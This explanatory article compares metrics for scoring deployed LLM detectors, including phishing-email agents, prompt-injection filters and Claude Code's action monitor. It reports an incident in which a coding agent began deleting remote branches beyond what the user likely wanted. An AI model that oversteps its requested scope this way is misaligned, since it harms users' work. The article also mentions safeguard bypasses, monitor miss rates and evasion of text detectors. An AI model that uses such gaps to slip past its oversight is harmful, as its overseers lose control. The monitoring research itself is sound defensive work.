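# Scoring deployed LLM detectors by their false alarms: detection, usability and adversarial robustness

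## What an LLM detector does and how its errors are counted

An LLM detector is a large language model, or a smaller classifier attached to one, that sorts incoming items into harmful and legitimate. The items may be emails, questions typed into a chatbot, or commands that a software agent is about to run. Companies use detectors because the items arrive faster than people can read them, and because keyword rules miss attacks written in ordinary language. Every detector lets some harmful items through and stops some legitimate ones. Researchers disagree about how to combine these two kinds of error when judging a detector.

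Detectors of AI-written text face the same scoring problem. They make a useful comparison because a false alarm affects a particular person, such as a student who wrote her own essay.

### Three detectors in use

Email assistants built on language models now summarise, sort and sometimes act on incoming mail. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, modelled an agent that reads a message and, without human review, either proceeds with its links or blocks them. Litvak's benchmark, PhishNChips, tested 11 models under 10 system prompts on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. A system prompt is the standing instruction that an operator gives a model, usually out of the user's sight. Each pairing of a model with a system prompt is a configuration, and PhishNChips covers 110 of them. Configurations are the right thing to score because they are what organisations deploy.

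A prompt filter checks the input to a chatbot. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models, including the current Fable 5.2. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model usually answers instead. Other filters look for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. Microsoft's Prompt Shields scan for it in users' prompts and in the documents and web pages that a model reads for them.

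An action monitor watches what an agent does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. The agent can read files and make edits inside the project unchecked, but a classifier examines shell commands, web requests and other risky steps before they run. The monitor is meant for cases like one in Anthropic's incident log, where a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it started deleting branches on the remote server, which the user may not have wanted.

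### Advising and acting

Some detectors only advise a person, while others return verdicts that take effect automatically, and a single setting can determine which. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for example, let the operator choose between "annotate" and "block", and report separately whether they detected an attack and whether they filtered the request. Microsoft suggests that customers who get too many false positives switch from blocking to annotating. The detector makes the same mistakes after the switch, but they no longer block users' requests.

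A detector can also act on one verdict and advise on the other. Microsoft sells an agent that examines emails employees have reported as phishing. According to Microsoft, the agent closes the alert when it finds the email harmless and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it finds the email malicious. Wrongly flagging a harmless email therefore takes up an analyst's time, while wrongly clearing a phishing email removes it from the analysts' queue.

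When Claude Code's monitor blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent tries another approach. A person steps in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic says a false alarm results in a single retry, whereas in Litvak's email agent the same false alarm would mean a lost message.

When a detector only advises and a person makes the final decision, safety depends on that person paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands, one of which the experimenters had swapped for a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was testing its own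 product, so the gap may be smaller on real projects, though it would have to shrink a great deal before human approval looked like the stronger check.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 emails reach a detector, and 100 of them are phishing. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Detector blocks | Detector lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
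| Legitimate | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means the detector flagged the item, and "true" or "false" indicates whether the detector was right. All the basic measures are calculated from these four cells.

- **Base rate**: the share of all items that are harmful, 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- **Recall**, or the true-positive rate: the share of harmful items that the detector catches, 90 of 100, or 90%. The other 10% is the false-negative rate, which Litvak calls the bypass rate.
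- **False-positive rate (FPR)**: the share of legitimate items that the detector wrongly flags, 45 of 900, or 5%.
- **Precision**: the share of flagged items that really are harmful, 90 of 135, or 67%.
- **F1**: the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.77.
- **Recall minus FPR**: 90% less 5%, or 85 points. Statisticians know it as Youden's J, and Litvak calls it Net Effectiveness.

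The FPR is different from the share of alarms that are false, though people often confuse the two. In the table the FPR is 5%, yet one blocked email in three is legitimate, because the 5% applies to legitimate emails, which far outnumber harmful ones. Precision therefore falls as harmful items become rarer, even when the detector stays the same. A base rate of 10% is already high. Even among the emails that employees report, more than 90% turn out to be harmless in most organisations, according to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog.

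A rule that blocks everything catches all 100 phishing emails, so its recall is 100%. It also blocks all 900 legitimate emails, so its FPR is 100% and its Recall minus FPR is zero. A rule that lets everything through also scores zero, although it sorts 90% of the emails correctly. The main advantage of Recall minus FPR is that a detector that ignores its input scores zero.

A real detector can catch most harmful items by flagging most items, harmful or not. *StepShield*, a 2026 benchmark of monitors for misbehaving agents, includes a pattern-matching monitor with 86% recall and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 78%. In the test set, 8.1% of all items were harmful, compared with 8.9% of those the monitor flagged, so an alarm was almost no evidence that an item was harmful. A language model judge on the same benchmark reached 95.4% recall at 5.6% FPR, and about 60% of its alarms were genuine.

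### Scored detectors and yes-or-no detectors

Many classifiers output a number, say between 0 and 1, and the detector flags an item when that number is above a threshold the operator picks. Suppose the detector in the table works this way, with its threshold at 0.5. Moving the threshold changes the counts on the same 1,000 emails.

| Threshold | Phishing caught (of 100) | Legitimate blocked (of 900) | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 | Recall minus FPR |
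|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% | 0.71 | 59 points |
| 0.5 | 90 | 45 | 90% | 5% | 67% | 0.77 | 85 points |
| 0.2 | 97 | 180 | 97% | 20% | 35% | 0.51 | 77 points |
| 0 (block everything) | 100 | 900 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.18 | 0 points |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that the detector scores a random harmful item above a random legitimate one, counting ties as half. Connecting the points from the four rows and the origin with straight lines gives an area of about 0.96, so the detector correctly orders about 96% of the 90,000 possible pairs of one phishing email and one legitimate email. Random scoring would give 0.5. The AUROC summarizes the whole curve, so an operator who needs to know how the detector performs at 1% FPR has to look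 at the first row.

Two reasonable scores also rank the table's thresholds differently. F1 is higher at 0.9 than at 0.2, while Recall minus FPR is higher at 0.2. F1 includes precision, so the 180 blocked emails lower it sharply, and it leaves out the true negatives. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, objects to F1, and to recall or precision used alone, because a system that is worse at telling the classes apart can score higher on them. Powers's preferred measure, Informedness, is the same as Recall minus FPR. But it gives one point of recall the same weight as one point of FPR, and in this table a point of recall is one phishing email while a point of FPR is nine legitimate ones. An office that loses 180 good emails in every thousand messages might well prefer to use F1.

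There is more than one way to choose the threshold. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, picked the one that gave the best F1, averaged over both classes, on a set of validation prompts, and froze it before testing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, instead set one filter's threshold by its false alarms, so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They then measured how well the filter resisted attacks.

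Other detectors return only yes or no. Prompt Shields give true-or-false answers without a risk probability, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Azure Prompt Shields*, so customers have no threshold to adjust. Litvak's email agents also had to give a binary answer, 1 for "proceed" or 0 for "block", but changing the system prompt shifted their errors as moving a threshold would. Averaged over the 11 models, agents let through 7% of phishing and blocked 57% of legitimate mail when the prompt put security first, compared with 55% and 26% when it put efficiency first. On the same emails, GPT-4o-mini went from missing under 1% of phishing to missing 97%.

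A system prompt is a clumsier control than a threshold, though. Lowering a threshold can only raise recall and FPR or leave them unchanged, whereas rewording a prompt can increase both kinds of error. With Litvak's "helpful" prompt, the detector missed 40% of phishing and blocked 36% of legitimate mail, compared with 30% for each with the "balanced" prompt. Each prompt gives a single point on the plot rather than a curve, so there is no AUROC, and an operator who wants exactly 1% FPR can only write another prompt and measure again.

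Claude Code's monitor shows the effect of the prompt's wording in a deployed product. In the first pass, the model is instructed to err toward blocking and answers yes or no without reasoning. This pass had an FPR of 8.5% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. The same model then checks the flagged actions in a second pass, using the same prompt with a different final instruction that asks for careful reasoning. Adding the second pass lowers the FPR to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

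### Three aims that compete

Operators want a detector to catch harm, leave legitimate use alone, and keep working after attackers have studied it. The tables above show that the first two aims conflict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists all three as requirements for its classifiers.

The third aim, adversarial robustness, has no cell of its own in the table. Recall is measured on a particular set of attacks, and an attacker who adapts changes what is in the phishing row while the detector stays the same. In PhishNChips, the most successful prompts told the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. The two differ in ordinary phishing, but an attacker can register one domain for about ten dollars and use it for both. Some of those prompts lost half their recall against this domain-matched phishing. None of the 110 configurations was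 best on all three aims.

Defending against attackers who adapt can also cause more false alarms for legitimate users. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

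### Where people differ

The sharpest disagreement is over how heavily to weigh false alarms. Litvak treats a high FPR in email as a hard limit that high recall cannot offset, and proposes a score, Safetility, that collapses once the FPR passes about 10%. Anthropic accepted many false alarms when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew that most of the people affected were legitimate users, but judged that a single serious misuse could be catastrophic. In August it narrowed the filter and cut these blocks by about 85%. Both positions are defensible, and they imply different scores. Neither establishes how many false alarms people will tolerate before they switch a detector off or stop reading its warnings.

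Researchers also disagree about what to measure. They commonly report AUROC or F1, but Akinrele and Gowda found that the detectors that ranked prompts best overall did not always catch the most attacks at a low false-positive rate (FPR). If that holds widely, the choice of score can affect which detector a company buys.

A detector's FPR on one test may not hold on other data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), the prompt-injection detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in an agent benchmark. Those false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the agent's tasks, since one is enough to halt a task with many steps.

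People differ on whether detectors can recover the performance they lose to adaptive attackers. Litvak thinks detectors lack information, because the text of an email does not show how old its domain is or what the linked page does. Litvak expects tools that look up such facts to recover much of the loss. PhishNChips tested only prompts, not such tools.

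## A single score with a steep penalty for false alarms

An operator choosing among 110 configurations wants one number to sort them by. The obvious candidate, Recall minus FPR, can make a poor email agent look good. GPT-5.2 with Litvak's "balanced" prompt catches 81.5% of phishing but blocks 22.2% of legitimate mail, which in a real office would mean losing more than one good message in five, and it still scores a respectable 59 points.

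Litvak calls false positives "a hard operational boundary that determines whether an agent is deployable". The argument is strongest for an agent that acts without human review. Recall only matters while the agent is switched on, and an office that keeps missing invoices and meeting invitations because of false alarms will switch it off. Litvak wants a score that stops extra recall from making up for extra false alarms once false alarms become common.

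Akinrele and Gowda also write that a prompt filter with acceptable overall metrics may be unfit for use if it blocks too many legitimate prompts, because the blocks interrupt work, add costs and reduce trust in the filter. They respond by testing detectors at low false-positive rates, while Litvak builds a limit on false positives into the score.

### The PhishNChips benchmark

The 1,000 phishing emails contain real malicious links from two public feeds, PhishTank and OpenPhish, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote the text around them. Litvak preferred synthetic text partly because it is hard to hold real phishing emails constant while changing the prompt, as their links stop working within hours and their writing varies in quality. Litvak also considers the clumsy phishing in older collections unrepresentative, because attackers now write with language models.

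The 11 models are fast, cheap ones such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Litvak left out slower reasoning models because few operators would run one on every email. Of the ten prompts, six give the model a role or an attitude, from security first to efficiency first. Three tell it to compare the sender's domain with the link's, and one adds a warning that attackers can make the two match. Every model judged every email under every prompt, producing 220,000 verdicts. Litvak set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to 0 so that differences between runs would come from the prompts.

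The ten prompts differ in both the system prompt and the question put to the model. To separate the two effects, Litvak ran a side experiment on two Gemini models, combining neutral and security-minded system prompts with neutral and security-minded questions. The security-minded system prompt raised recall by 32 points on Gemini 3 Flash and 37 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the security-minded question raised it by 1 and 11. But Litvak reports only recall for this experiment, and a prompt can raise recall just by making a model block more.

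Any score based on false alarms depends on the legitimate emails, which make up half the dataset. Litvak counted one of these emails as valid if at least 6 of the 11 models had approved it under at least one of the six role prompts, and 987 of the 1,000 passed. The check is lenient because several of those prompts urge the model to let mail through, and the models doing the checking are the ones under test. Almost all the legitimate emails also link to the sender's own domain, which makes prompts that tell the model to look for this match seem better than they are.

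The models received the sender, subject, body and raw links, but no sender authentication or record of past correspondence. Litvak therefore considers the recall figures conservative, but concedes that raw links may help a model more than the hidden links in an ordinary formatted email. Llama 4 Scout failed to give a readable 1 or 0 about 20% of the time. After retries, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were also being tested in the benchmark, helped settle the unclear cases, so Llama's results are less reliable than the others.

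### The formula

Litvak's formula for Safetility is:

**Safetility = recall² × 1 / (1 + (FPR / τ)⁵), with τ = 10%**

Squaring recall makes misses count more than proportionally. A detector with 90% recall starts from 0.81, and one with 50% recall starts from 0.25.

The fraction is the penalty for false alarms. It has the shape of a Hill function, which biochemists use to describe how a response changes with the dose of a drug. With no false alarms, it equals 1 and leaves the score unchanged. When the FPR equals τ (tau), it is one half. The exponent sets how steeply it falls. At twice τ, an exponent of 1 would leave a third of the score, while Litvak's exponent of 5 leaves 3%.

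| FPR | Penalty factor | Safetility at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 81.0% |
| 5% | 0.97 | 78.5% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 40.5% |
| 20% | 0.03 | 2.5% |

Grok 4.1 Fast has the highest score in the benchmark, 90.7%, with 96.7% recall at 5.0% FPR. Its recall squared is 0.935. Its FPR is half of tau, so the penalty factor is 1/(1 + 0.5^5), or 0.970. The score is the product of these two numbers.

For GPT-5.2 under the "balanced" prompt, recall squared is 0.664. The FPR is 2.22 times tau, and 2.22 to the fifth power is about 54, so the penalty factor is 1/55, or 0.018. Multiplying the two gives a score of 1.2%. Perfect recall would raise it only to 1.8%, which is what Litvak means by a boundary.

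Grok earned its top score with a prompt that included the sentence "A missed phishing email is worse than a false positive." With the same prompt, DeepSeek v3.2 had 99.8% recall and an 89.7% FPR, which gave it a score that rounds to zero. Instructing a model to give less weight to false alarms evidently doesn't determine how many it will raise.

Litvak recommends four of the 110 configurations against ordinary phishing, all with scores above 85%. (All four do much worse on domain-matched phishing.)

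| Configuration | Recall | FPR | Safetility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, check domains and lean toward blocking | 96.7% | 5.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.2, check domains and distrust the text | 93.4% | 2.0% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, check domains | 93.7% | 3.8% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, check domains and distrust the text | 94.3% | 5.2% | 85.7% |

The 85% cut-off is a separate choice that doesn't follow from the formula. In effect, it excludes any configuration with recall below 92%, regardless of its FPR, and any with an FPR above 7%, regardless of its recall. A cut-off of 90% would have left only Grok.

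### Testing the formula

Safetility separates usable detectors from unusable ones very well, but it is much worse at distinguishing between usable ones. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of phishing, one with an FPR of 0.1% and the other with 4%. Out of 1,000 legitimate emails, the first blocks 1 and the second blocks 40, yet they score 81.0% and 80.2%. Half a point of extra recall would put the second detector ahead, which seems backwards for an office that needs to receive its legitimate email.

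Close to tau, the score has the opposite problem, because small differences in the FPR change it a lot. Suppose a detector with 90% recall blocks 100 of the 1,000 legitimate emails. The 95% confidence interval for its FPR is about 8.3% to 12.0%, and Safetility falls from 58% to 23% over that range. Litvak reports confidence intervals for recall and FPR, but an interval for the score is even more important when the FPR is near tau.

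Litvak chose the square, the exponent and tau without deriving them from data on how much harm errors cause or how users behave, and each choice affects the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash at its best catches 81.9% of phishing with an FPR of 0.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 catches 90.9% with an FPR of 7.1%. Haiku scores slightly higher in Litvak's table, 69% to 67%, but without the square Gemini would lead by 82% to 77%. Changing tau has a larger effect. Setting it at 5% would cut Grok's winning score from 91% to 47%, and setting it at 1% would cut it to 0.03%.

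The formula also lets recall and false alarms trade against each other at the limit, so it isn't quite the hard boundary that Litvak describes. A detector with perfect recall and an FPR of exactly 10% scores 50%, the same as one that catches 71% of phishing with no false alarms. Litvak's own judgements are somewhat inconsistent too. Litvak treats GPT-5.2's FPR of 22.2% as unacceptable, but when two models reach 15.9% and 20.9% under the prompt that warns about matching domains, Litvak describes them as approaching but not exceeding what an operator might tolerate. At those rates the formula removes 91% and 98% of the score.

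Because the penalty is so steep, averaging recall and FPR across models before computing the score can hide a usable model. Litvak reports that none of the six role prompts scores above 0.5%, but calculates those scores from recall and FPR averaged over the 11 models. For example, if two models have 90% recall and FPRs of 1% and 39%, their average FPR is 20%, which gives a score of 2.5%. The average of their separate scores is about 41%, because the first model is usable. Litvak's conclusion probably still holds, since the best model across the six role prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reaches only 17.4% when its own results are averaged.

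A few of the printed scores don't follow from the formula. Litvak lists Gemini 3 Flash with 96.4% recall, 7.6% FPR and a Safetility of 78.1%. Those inputs give about 74%, and rounding explains less than one point of the gap. Claude Haiku's 68.9% should be about 70%. Most of the other entries match the formula. The Gemini error could matter because the table lists each model's highest-scoring prompt for checking domains. During development, a different prompt brought Gemini 3 Flash to 88% recall at 0.7% FPR, which gives a Safetility of 77%. If that result held on the full benchmark, the table shows the wrong prompt as this model's best.

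Litvak's reply to the complaint about tau is that every organisation should set its own. Fraud prevention may need a much lower limit than email, and the triage of threat reports may allow a higher one. For Litvak, the score's value lies in the principle of judging recall and FPR together. Letting operators choose tau also deals with the detectors at 0.1% and 4%, since an operator who cares about the difference can set tau at 1%, which reduces the second detector's score to nearly zero. But a Safetility figure is then meaningless without its tau, and nobody could compare the figures of two vendors who chose different limits. The reply also doesn't address the square or the exponent.

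Litvak keeps Recall minus FPR as the main measure and uses Safetility to identify configurations whose FPR is too high. Rejecting anything above 10% FPR and ranking the rest by recall would do that job almost as well. This simpler rule would pass a detector measured at 9.9% and fail one at 10.1%, while Safetility gives them almost the same score. The rule's big advantage is that everyone can see what limit the operator has set.

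### A gentler single score

A score can count false alarms without a limit like tau. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested monitors on attacks that someone spreads over many chat sessions, so that each session looks innocent on its own. The detection part of the score is the harmonic mean of recall and 1 − FPR:

**2 × recall × (1 − FPR) / (recall + 1 − FPR)**

Azarafrooz calls 1 − FPR "precision", but it is the share of legitimate items that the detector does not flag. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores zero. Azarafrooz presents the lack of any "magic threshold" as an advantage.

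This formula is more lenient than Safetility. GPT-5.2 under the "balanced" prompt scored 1.2% on Safetility but would get 80% here. In Azarafrooz's own tests, a judge that read each session separately caught all 26 attacks in one set and raised alarms on 12 of 28 harmless scenarios, an FPR of 43%, yet scored 0.73. Half of those harmless scenarios imitated attacks on purpose, so the judge would probably do better on ordinary traffic. Even so, operators might find the judge unbearable, which would be hard to tell from a score of 0.73.

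Azarafrooz then combined this detection score with a measure of running cost, weighting them 70% and 30%. A reader that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments of the conversations caught 25 of the 26 attacks, with 3 false alarms. One that read the entire log caught only 23, with 7 false alarms, yet got the higher total, 0.868 against 0.775. The cost measure tracks how stable a reader's stored fragments are, and the full-log reader stores none, so Azarafrooz had given it a placeholder value of 1. Azarafrooz calls the result "an accounting artifact" and compares the two on detection alone. With that placeholder, a full-log reader that never raised an alarm would still score 0.30. Safetility prevents this by multiplying its two parts, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero.

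### SHIELD

*Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) presents SHIELD, a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text. Its score also uses multiplication, but unlike Safetility it penalises detectors whose performance varies across kinds of text and source models. Users have to fix a detector's threshold before knowing what kind of text will arrive or which model wrote it, so a detector that works well on news articles and badly on product reviews is a problem even if its average is good.

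Their score, URSS (unified reliability-stability score), is the product of two parts:

**URSS = average W-AUROC × SFD**

W-AUROC is a weighted version of the AUROC. The ordinary AUROC averages recall over all false-positive rates (FPRs) from 0% to 100%, weighting each rate equally. In W-AUROC, the weight halves with each additional 5 percentage points of FPR, so half the weight lies below 5% FPR and only about 6% lies above 20%, where no school would use a detector. A detector that guesses at random has a W-AUROC of about 7%.

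SFD (stability under FPR deviation) measures how consistent a detector's FPR is across scenarios, such as different writing styles. For each scenario, Ayoobi and colleagues find the threshold that maximises Recall minus FPR and record the FPR there. They then compute exp(−λσ), where σ is the standard deviation of those rates and λ = 10 ln 2. A perfectly consistent detector scores 1, and the score halves with every 10 percentage points of standard deviation.

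Like tau, these constants are conventions. Ayoobi and colleagues chose the 5-point figure because researchers studying AI-written text commonly report recall at an FPR of 5% or less. They chose the 10-point figure to represent moderate but noticeable instability.

The data come from 87,500 human documents in English, in seven styles including news, Reddit answers, Amazon reviews and scientific abstracts. Seven small open models paraphrased each one, producing 612,500 AI texts. The budget did not cover commercial models such as ChatGPT or Claude. Ayoobi and colleagues tested Radar, a detector trained for the task, and six detectors that need no training and judge a text by how predictable its words are to a language model. Two of those six, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, did best on the unaltered paraphrases.

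| Paraphrasing model | Detector | AUROC | W-AUROC | SFD | URSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Binoculars | 93.8% | 69.9% | 47.0% | 32.9% |
| | Fast-DetectGPT | 93.1% | 74.7% | 60.7% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Binoculars | 95.4% | 74.0% | 55.2% | 40.9% |
| | Fast-DetectGPT | 94.6% | 80.3% | 60.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Binoculars | 90.6% | 59.4% | 46.2% | 27.4% |
| | Fast-DetectGPT | 89.2% | 62.1% | 62.1% | 38.6% |

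Binoculars has a higher AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT in all three comparisons but a lower URSS. Both parts of the URSS contribute to this, because Binoculars catches less at low false-positive rates and is less consistent. On Gemma's text, its SFD of 47.0% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 points in its FPR, against 7 points for Fast-DetectGPT. The contrast between AUROC and URSS is greatest on Reddit answers, where Binoculars has the best AUROC of all seven detectors and the worst URSS.

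Ayoobi and colleagues made the AI texts harder to detect by swapping words in three ways. One method blanked out words at random and let a model fill the gaps. Another replaced the words most typical of AI writing with words more typical of people, and a third made these targeted swaps over many rounds, a tenth of the words at a time. Random swaps alone cut URSS by 41% for Binoculars, 62% for Fast-DetectGPT and more than 90% for the other four untrained detectors. Ayoobi and colleagues find this worrying because random swaps resemble ordinary editing. That comparison is weak for the heaviest random swapping, which had to replace about 80% of the eligible words to do as much damage as the targeted methods.

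Some detectors became more stable as their detection got worse. After repeated targeted swaps on Gemma's text, the W-AUROC of Binoculars fell from 69.9% to 32.2% while its SFD rose from 47.0% to 59.3%. Ayoobi and colleagues suggest that once the texts look human, the detector performs poorly on all of them in much the same way. Because URSS multiplies the two measures, it still fell, from 32.9% to 19.1%, but it would have fallen to 15.1% if SFD hadn't changed. A detector that gave every text the same score would be perfectly consistent and would get a URSS of about 7%, provided that ties were always broken the same way. Radar scored lower, at 6.0%, on Gemma's text before any words were changed. Recall minus FPR would more sensibly give the constant-score detector zero.

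SFD has a deeper weakness, because it lets the threshold change from style to style. In an invented example, a detector's best threshold is 0.9 for news and 0.4 for reviews, with an FPR of 5% at each. Its SFD is a perfect 100%. But a school has to pick one threshold, and at 0.4 the detector might flag a third of human-written news. The argument for SHIELD rests on this need to fix a threshold in advance, so the natural test would be to fix one and measure how much the FPR varies across styles. SFD may well correlate with that variation, but Ayoobi and colleagues don't show that it does.

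SHIELD's attacks also change only the AI texts, so at a fixed threshold they cannot affect how many human texts a detector flags. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) argues that robustness tests have to alter both kinds of text, because character edits and paraphrasing distort human writing too. In its experiments, such edits raised false-positive rates while producing misleading gains in AUROC.

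The oddest result in SHIELD is that Radar improved under every kind of word swap. On Gemma's text, random swaps raised its AUROC from 76.7% to 89.0% and its URSS from 6.0% to 17.8%. Ayoobi and colleagues suggest that Radar's training against paraphrasing may be responsible, but *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of rewritten texts, gives some reason to doubt this. With the FPR held to 1%, Radar stayed reliable when a model rewrote AI text but got worse when a model rewrote human text, and every AI text in SHIELD began as human text. Another explanation is that Radar reacts to awkwardly swapped words whoever wrote them. If so, it would also flag more students who had edited their essays with a thesaurus, and SHIELD would record the change as an improvement. Running the same swaps on the human documents would show whether this explanation is right.

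## Scores that ignore the threshold, and recall at a fixed false-positive budget

Safetility and URSS both contain constants that their designers had to choose. Two older approaches need fewer. One scores a detector with a standard metric, usually AUROC, F1 or recall minus the false-positive rate (FPR), and leaves the operator to pick a threshold later. The other fixes the error rate that the operator can least tolerate, usually the FPR, and compares detectors on the other error rate.

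### The case for one standard number

A researcher who publishes a new detector usually doesn't know who will run it. A bank might accept one false alarm in a thousand, and a research lab one in ten. AUROC is useful to both because it summarizes performance across all thresholds. It also doesn't change with the base rate, so readers can compare papers whose test sets contain different shares of harmful items.

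AUROC also makes it possible to compare detectors that score on different scales. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors of AI-written text. For Pangram, a commercial detector, the threshold that maximized recall minus FPR was 0.002 on restaurant reviews and 1.0 on novels. Using a threshold of 0.5 for both Pangram and a rival would therefore make for a poor comparison. A revised version of the paper puts AUROC first, partly because vendors don't disclose how they set their own thresholds.

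The best argument for AUROC is probably that it depends less on any single email. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 legitimate emails, it is calculated from a million pairs. Recall at 0.1% FPR allows only one false alarm on the same emails, so the threshold has to sit just above the second-highest score among the legitimate ones. Replacing the email with that score could change the recall a lot.

F1 works even for yes-or-no detectors, which have no threshold to vary. It is the main ranking measure in *Detector Quality Metrics*, part of the documentation for garak, an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses. Garak uses detectors to recognise when a model has misbehaved, for example by going along with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round its safety training. A detector can have high precision while missing most failures, or high recall while raising too many false alarms,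 and F1 is low in both cases. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which seems reasonable here because a false alarm in a test report doesn't block anyone's message. The developers add that some uses may favour one over the other.

The grades that garak attaches to F1 are harder to defend, because F1 depends on the base rate. A detector is "excellent" above 0.8, "good" above 0.6, and "poor" between 0.2 and 0.4. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% FPR has an F1 of 0.92 if half the items are harmful, 0.77 if a tenth are, and 0.26 if one in a hundred is, so it could earn any of those three grades. When half the items are harmful, a detector that flags everything would score 0.67 and count as "good".

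Recall minus FPR has neither fault. Jabarian and Imas use it to find each detector's best threshold, so that none is penalized for a badly chosen one. They picked the thresholds using the same texts on which they then scored the detectors, which inflates all four detectors' scores.

### Fixing one error and measuring the other

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed which test detects the most true positives at a fixed false-alarm rate. The test, given by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, computes how many times likelier each observation is under one hypothesis than under the other, and flags those with the highest ratios, up to the allowed false-alarm rate. Statisticians call this the most powerful test at that level.

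Suppose an email filter can see only whether a link's domain differs from the sender's and whether the tone is urgent. (The numbers are invented.)

| Email | Share of phishing | Share of legitimate mail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched link, urgent tone | 40% | 0.5% | 80 |
| Mismatched link only | 30% | 1.5% | 20 |
| Urgent tone only | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Neither | 10% | 88% | 0.1 |

With a false-positive budget of 2%, the filter should flag the first two rows, which catches 70% of phishing. Flagging the third row as well would add 20 points of recall but block another 10% of legitimate mail. With a budget of 1%, the filter can flag all of the first row and a random third of the second, which catches 50% of phishing.

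The lemma leaves open whether anyone should fix the FPR, but it implies that a perfect detector would be the same for every budget, because the order of the ratios never changes. Its ROC curve would lie on or above every other curve, so it would also have the highest AUROC. The two approaches can only give different rankings of imperfect detectors, which in practice means all detectors, since nobody knows the true ratios for emails or prompts.

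### Averages that hide the low end

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) used the lemma to argue against average scores. They studied privacy attacks in which someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Many earlier papers had judged these attacks by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and 1 − FPR, which ranks attacks exactly as Recall minus FPR does.

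"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely, while the second is practically useless.

Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in published attacks. On an image classifier, a simple attack that guesses "member" when the model's error on a record is small had a balanced accuracy of 59.4%, but identified no members at 0.1% FPR. Another attack had a lower balanced accuracy, 53.5%, but identified 2.2% of members at the same FPR. AUROC has a similar weakness because it averages over every FPR, including rates far too high for a practical attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting recall at a fixed low FPR, such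 as 0.1% or 0.001%, and always publishing the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which stretch out the low end.

Only part of this argument applies to LLM detectors. The complaint about irrelevant FPRs does, since no office would run a filter that blocks half its mail. But an attacker who exposes a few people has already done harm, whereas a phishing filter that caught 0.1% of phishing with certainty would be worthless. An operator therefore needs high recall as well as few false alarms.

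### When two curves cross

The following two detectors are invented. Straight lines join the points, starting at zero recall and zero FPR.

| | Recall at 1% FPR | at 5% | at 20% | at 100% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 30% | 90% | 99% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Detector B | 70% | 75% | 85% | 100% | 0.89 |

Detector A has the higher AUROC, but an operator with a 1% false-positive budget should choose B, whose recall at that rate is more than twice A's. Their ROC curves cross at a false-positive rate (FPR) of about 3.9%, where both detectors have 74% recall. Nearly four-fifths of A's lead in AUROC comes from FPRs above 20%.

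A also scores higher on recall minus FPR, by 85 points to 70, when each detector uses its best threshold. The F1 ranking depends on the share of harmful items in the test set. A leads by 0.92 to 0.83 when half the items are harmful, but B leads by 0.78 to 0.77 when a tenth are.

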